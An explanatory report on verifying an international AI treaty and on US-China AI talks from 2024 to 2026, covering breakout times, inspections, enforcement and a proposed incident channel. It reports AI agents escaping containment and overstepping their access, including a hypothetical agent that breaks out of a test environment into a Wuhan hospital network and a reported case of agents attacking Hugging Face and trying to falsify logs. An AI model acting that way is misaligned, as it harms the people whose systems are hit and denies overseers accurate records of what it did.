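A breakout is a sudden or secret move to exceed an agreed limit before others can respond. Suppose a state has a million AI chips and hides 5 per cent of them. Each hidden chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum. The state wants to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest run of 2025. The 50,000 hidden chips together do 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes

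5 × 10²⁶ / (2 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. If better algorithms let the state train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, it needs only 29 days. The table shows how the time changes with the share of chips it hides.

| Share hidden | Today's algorithms | Three times as efficient | Ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 per cent** | 1,447 days | 482 days | 145 days |
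| **5 per cent** | 289 days | 96 days | 29 days |
| **10 per cent** | 145 days | 48 days | 14 days |

Suppose the rival has a 20 per cent chance of discovering the project in any given month. It has an 88 per cent chance of finding out before a 290-day run finishes, but only a 19 per cent chance if the run takes 29 days, because equally good inspectors have much less time. In the trust dilemma described earlier, early detection made restraint worthwhile for a wary state. Shortening the run this much through a tenfold gain in efficiency would remove most of that protection.

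The example is in some ways too pessimistic. Fifty thousand H100s would draw 35 megawatts, not counting cooling, and Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites that draw a fifth as much. A state could also need several attempts to train a good model.

It is too optimistic in another way, because the state might not bother to hide. If it expelled the inspectors and used all its million chips, it could complete the same run in about two weeks. A rival would easily detect this but would have very little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence may make breakout too quick. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI services it already uses.

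How much warning a treaty gives also depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, the 50,000 hidden chips could train one in only 14 hours. A lower compute limit gives more warning only if dangerous models need much more compute than the limit allows.

### Training needs less compute every year

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the tenfold gain in the example takes about two years. A single discovery can also greatly reduce the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven, which would cut 290 days to 40.

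The limit on unregistered chips would have to shrink too. After three years of such progress, 16 chips could do what 432 did at the start. Eventually the treaty would have to cover home computers, which Scher and colleagues say is not clearly possible or desirable.

Scher and colleagues want to ban the research for this reason, though they say they are not excited about it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview and keep track of. Auditors could also work inside former AI companies. Such monitoring might expose a large secret team, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting much attention. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify, yet the limits on chips depend on it.

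### Models can improve after training

A limit on training also misses some of the ways a finished model can improve. Developers can train it further on particular tasks, let it work on a problem for longer, or find better instructions for it. The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of old models, but not better instructions or longer working time, because these don't change the model. The technical body would test models and lower the limits if the models turned out to be more capable than expected, but it couldn't recall models that developers had already published. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the treaty would allow.

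Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop before anyone builds a model that can do much of AI research by itself. Once such a model exists, inspectors have to check how people use it as well as what they train, which is much harder. A secret project would also need fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously have this ability. A year later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies were asking for ways to pace "automated AI development". If the employees are right about how soon it will come, the draft may already need much stricter rules on the use of existing models.

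### Inspectors would learn secrets

Inspections raise the transparency-security trade-off again. To get approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. The inspectors could not take copies, but they could remember useful ideas. The permitted runs would be small by today's standards and could use only methods from an approved list, so they should contain fewer valuable secrets than a frontier run.

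Military and intelligence data centres are harder to check. Scher and colleagues would allow these sites more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. This protects their secrets but leaves the weakest checks where a government would find it easiest to cheat. The guarantee processor would help most here, since it could report only whether a chip had obeyed the rules. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always reach a deal if inspectors learn only whether each side has complied.

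The register of chips would also be a list of targets, like the survey of Soviet atomic resources that Baruch wanted in 1946. Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a few known places partly so that other countries can disable them if the treaty fails. This may reassure a government that trusts the treaty, but its generals will notice that the rival knows where their country's most valuable computers are.

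### Who would punish a cheat

Members would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, Article XII would let any member take "protective actions" against a project that threatened to produce superintelligence, including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues think that stating this openly makes the threat clearer and lets the treaty limit it.

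The promise not to retaliate is the least believable in the draft. If China bombed an American data centre, Washington would probably dispute the evidence, and nobody could make it honour Article XII. The Executive Council couldn't settle the dispute, because it decides by consensus and the accused country could veto any decision. These rules might work against a small country that both powers wanted to stop. Between the United States and China, the realistic punishment is for the honest side to leave the treaty and resume its own programme, but the draft makes leaving very slow.

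Scher and colleagues also mention giving the United States and China switches that could permanently disable each other's chips, or building chips that stop working unless both countries keep renewing their licences. Unlike the other proposals, these deal directly with the commitment problem, since a government that went back on the treaty would lose its chips. Katzke and Futerman call the general idea a commitment device, which changes a state's incentives so that keeping its word is always in its interest. But a switch that can enforce a treaty can also be used to shut down hospitals and banks that rely on AI. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit a hidden flaw in a licensing system to restrict the other's chips. Neither government would accept such a switch until it was sure that the other could use it only in response to cheating, and nobody has built one that guarantees this.

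### Starting with smaller steps

Scher and colleagues say that governments don't currently have the political will for their treaty. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium could serve both countries' interests, but accept that it might still fail because neither could verify the other's compliance. Better verification tools would remove that obstacle, but they would not make governments want a limit.

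Scher and colleagues suggest a series of less demanding steps. The two countries could begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. They could then warn each other before very large training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and data centres. They would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after these steps. If one government cheated at an early stage, the other would lose some information but keep all its AI chips.

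Research on verification could start before any of this, and is close to what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* requested. It would not slow any American company or require trust in China. If secure chips take two to five years to develop, and the old ones then take more time to replace or refit, a president who decides in 2029 to seek a treaty will depend on research that governments fund now.

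## The talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have discussed AI at several official meetings since 2024 but have not negotiated any limit on its development. The most practical result of the talks is a promise to warn each other when an AI system causes a serious incident. The table lists the five main meetings, none of which produced a signed treaty.

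| Meeting | What they agreed | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Separate statements with different complaints |
| **Lima, November 2024** | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nearly the same sentence from both governments |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | To hold government talks on AI | China's foreign ministry and the US Treasury Secretary |
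| **Washington, September 2026** | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Nearly the same text from both governments |
| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | Humans should be involved in major military decisions | The US Treasury Secretary |

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start AI talks when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, as Fudan University recounts. Officials met in Geneva six months later. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which treated the meeting as a specialised discussion of AI risks. The Chinese saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had been. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to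 American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required very little of them, because neither government is known to have wanted a computer to start a nuclear war, and the United States had already made human control its policy in 2022. The affirmation also doesn't cover the information behind that decision, so a president could abide by it and still order a launch because an AI had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

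### A new start in Beijing

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports.

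Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). This is easier to discuss than each other's AI programmes because neither side has to accuse the other. Yet in early September Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, still called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

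### Two versions of the September agreement

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September to prepare for Xi's state visit. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. When the visit ended, each government published a list of results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from the White House fact sheet and the Chinese State Council's statement.

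| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

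The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name. Mint reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement should be harmless as long as both sides mean AI in general. If anyone later read the term in the sense researchers use, the channel would cover only systems that don't exist yet.

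The two governments disagree more seriously about what the talks are for. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Three days after the White House published its text, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Before the summit, Trump had announced that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. At the White House, Xi spoke about keeping AI under human control.

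The AI talks are part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry says He and Bessent set up the dialogue under their existing trade mechanism and held its first session that same week, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue two senior officials who meet often and have their presidents' attention, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt talks about runaway AI. Military communications are on a separate track, which the two governments agreed to speed up at the same summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

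In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He had earlier suggested they might discuss AI agents nobody can control, and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from terrorists and other private groups.

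### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described the agreement in three ways, which AsiaOne quotes:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
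- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would cover every drone strike, while the last would allow a general to approve an invasion and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets for the rest of the war. The last version would also permit the use of the Anthropic chatbot that helped pick nearly 1,000 targets in a day during the war with Iran. All three versions might permit it if a person glanced at each target.

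China's account does not mention military decisions. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the official news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. He had said much the same at the White House in September, so the Chinese account contains no new commitment. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report named no limits on military systems either. Beijing may have agreed to more than it published, or Bessent may have described a general remark as an agreement.

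TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said what counts as a major action, how much a human must do, or how anyone would check compliance. The Lima statement was narrower but firmer, because both governments published it and it is clear what using a nuclear weapon means.

### Why warnings came first

A warning about an accident is useful to the country that sends it. Suppose an American AI system damages something in China by mistake. Let *p* be the chance that China takes this for an attack and retaliates if it hears nothing, and *q* the chance that it retaliates after a warning. Retaliation would cost the United States *L*, and the warning costs *c* in embarrassment and lost secrets. The United States should send it if

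(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*.

If a warning reduces the risk of retaliation from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, and retaliation would do 100 units of damage, the warning prevents 20 units of damage on average. It is worth sending unless it would reveal secrets whose loss would do more damage than that.

The formula doesn't cover whether China would send warnings in return or whether it is still racing. In the trust dilemma, a state that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result, but a state that sends warnings and never receives any is not much worse off than it was without the agreement. It therefore doesn't need inspectors and can stop at any time. Even a president who wants no limits on AI can want such an agreement, which is probably why Trump accepted it.

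The other side might still not believe the warning, since a country that had attacked on purpose would also want to call the attack an accident. A false warning could delay the victim's response while the attack continued.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline was a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's most important letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington, and he had his final message read out on Moscow radio because that was quicker. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August.

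The best-known early use of the hotline between Washington and Moscow resembled an accident warning. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The Soviets had ships in the area and could check this by watching where the planes went. In 1971 the two countries also promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion.

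The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 was meant to prevent accidents. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of one another, use agreed signals and not aim their guns at passing ships. Naval officers from both sides met every year to go through complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either country could build, and both kept building. It also didn't settle the political disputes behind some of the incidents. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

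The September agreement resembles the hotline much more than the naval rules. An AI version of the naval rules might require developers to cut their agents off from the internet while testing them for hacking skills. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods could lead to a rule like this, though exchanging methods would not oblige anyone to use them.

The United States and China already have a forum for naval and air safety under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a similar forum for AI, in which officials would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, set notification procedures, and review each incident. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both countries see some value in them.

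The maritime talks are a mixed precedent for an AI channel. Beijing cancelled them in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call. Some Chinese strategists also worry that safety arrangements encourage American forces to take more risks near China. That objection would apply less to an AI channel, since escaped AI agents don't involve patrols near a country's coast, but Beijing could still refuse to answer calls to show its anger.

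### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that can find software flaws. The agent escapes the test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital in Wuhan. Two days later it accidentally shuts down the patient records, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away.

The governments would first need to agree on a threshold for warnings. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Washington would then have to warn Beijing as soon as it learned of the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. Under that rule, Washington would not have to warn Beijing until the harm had already begun. But a very low threshold would produce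 so many messages that officials might stop reading them. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson would quickly notify both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or something equally critical, which suggests having more than one threshold.

The American government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. California's law gives developers up to fifteen days to report to the state in most cases. Since November 2025, China has required organisations to report serious cyber incidents on their own networks within hours. The Chinese government could therefore hear from the hospital on the day the records went down, before the American government had heard anything from the company. The company might not know by then either. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents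 had probably attacked Hugging Face.

Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This duty would be even harder for China to carry out, because many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. American companies mostly run their best models in data centres they control, so they have records of what an agent did. If someone in a third country ran a Chinese model that broke into an Ohio hospital's computers, the model's developer would probably learn of it from the news.

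Washington would then have to convince Beijing that the breach was an accident. Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent, and expects a country always to send a warning after an accident. Receiving a warning leaves that estimate unchanged if Beijing thinks every attacker would send one too, but lowers it to about 10 per cent if Beijing thinks only one attacker in four would. A warning is more convincing if sending it would have undermined a deliberate attack, for example because it arrived before the hospital noticed the intruder and explained how to remove it. This is another reason to prefer Triolo's early trigger to one that requires serious harm.

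The company's logs would be better evidence, but they could reveal how its model works and which flaws it knows how to exploit. Beijing would have to describe the hospital's network to check the logs. The agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, so Chinese investigators would have good reason to ask for more than one record. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how the two sides protect this kind of information.

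*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends keeping the channel voluntary and narrow, using it routinely, and handling government attacks outside it. Routine use makes sense because the staff would know one another before a crisis. The rule on government attacks is harder to apply, because if an incident hit a Chinese hospital, nobody in Beijing would know on the first day whether it was an accident or a CIA attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that states could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. The channel would therefore have to accept unclear cases and move them elsewhere only if they turned out to be government attacks.

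Neither government has said publicly who would receive the warning or what would happen next. The sender might owe the hospital technical help or compensation, or it might owe nothing beyond the warning.

### Hopes and doubts

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows, though he still sees some value in talks that help each government understand the risks. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied if each country explained how it saw the dangers and what it could do about them at home.

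Cold War history partly supports Sisson's hope. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and the two superpowers signed their first limits on nuclear missiles the day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. But the same improvement in relations made both the small and the large agreements possible, so the hotline may have contributed very little to the test ban. A more practical reason for hope is that a working channel would need domestic reporting rules. A government that made its companies report accidents so that it could warn Beijing would also learn much more about its own AI industry.

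The arrangement currently relies heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them ran things, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029. The 2024 talks lapsed after a single round, although they involved more specialised agencies than the current talks do.

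As of 4 December 2026, neither government appears to have announced holding the session promised for November. They may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that session, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would be there, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). They will also have to deal with a package of tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January, which could leave little time for AI.

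A wider agreement at the G20 meeting in Miami looks unlikely, because the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that Burnham would need both American and Chinese approval and will probably start with private talks instead of proposing anything substantial in Miami.
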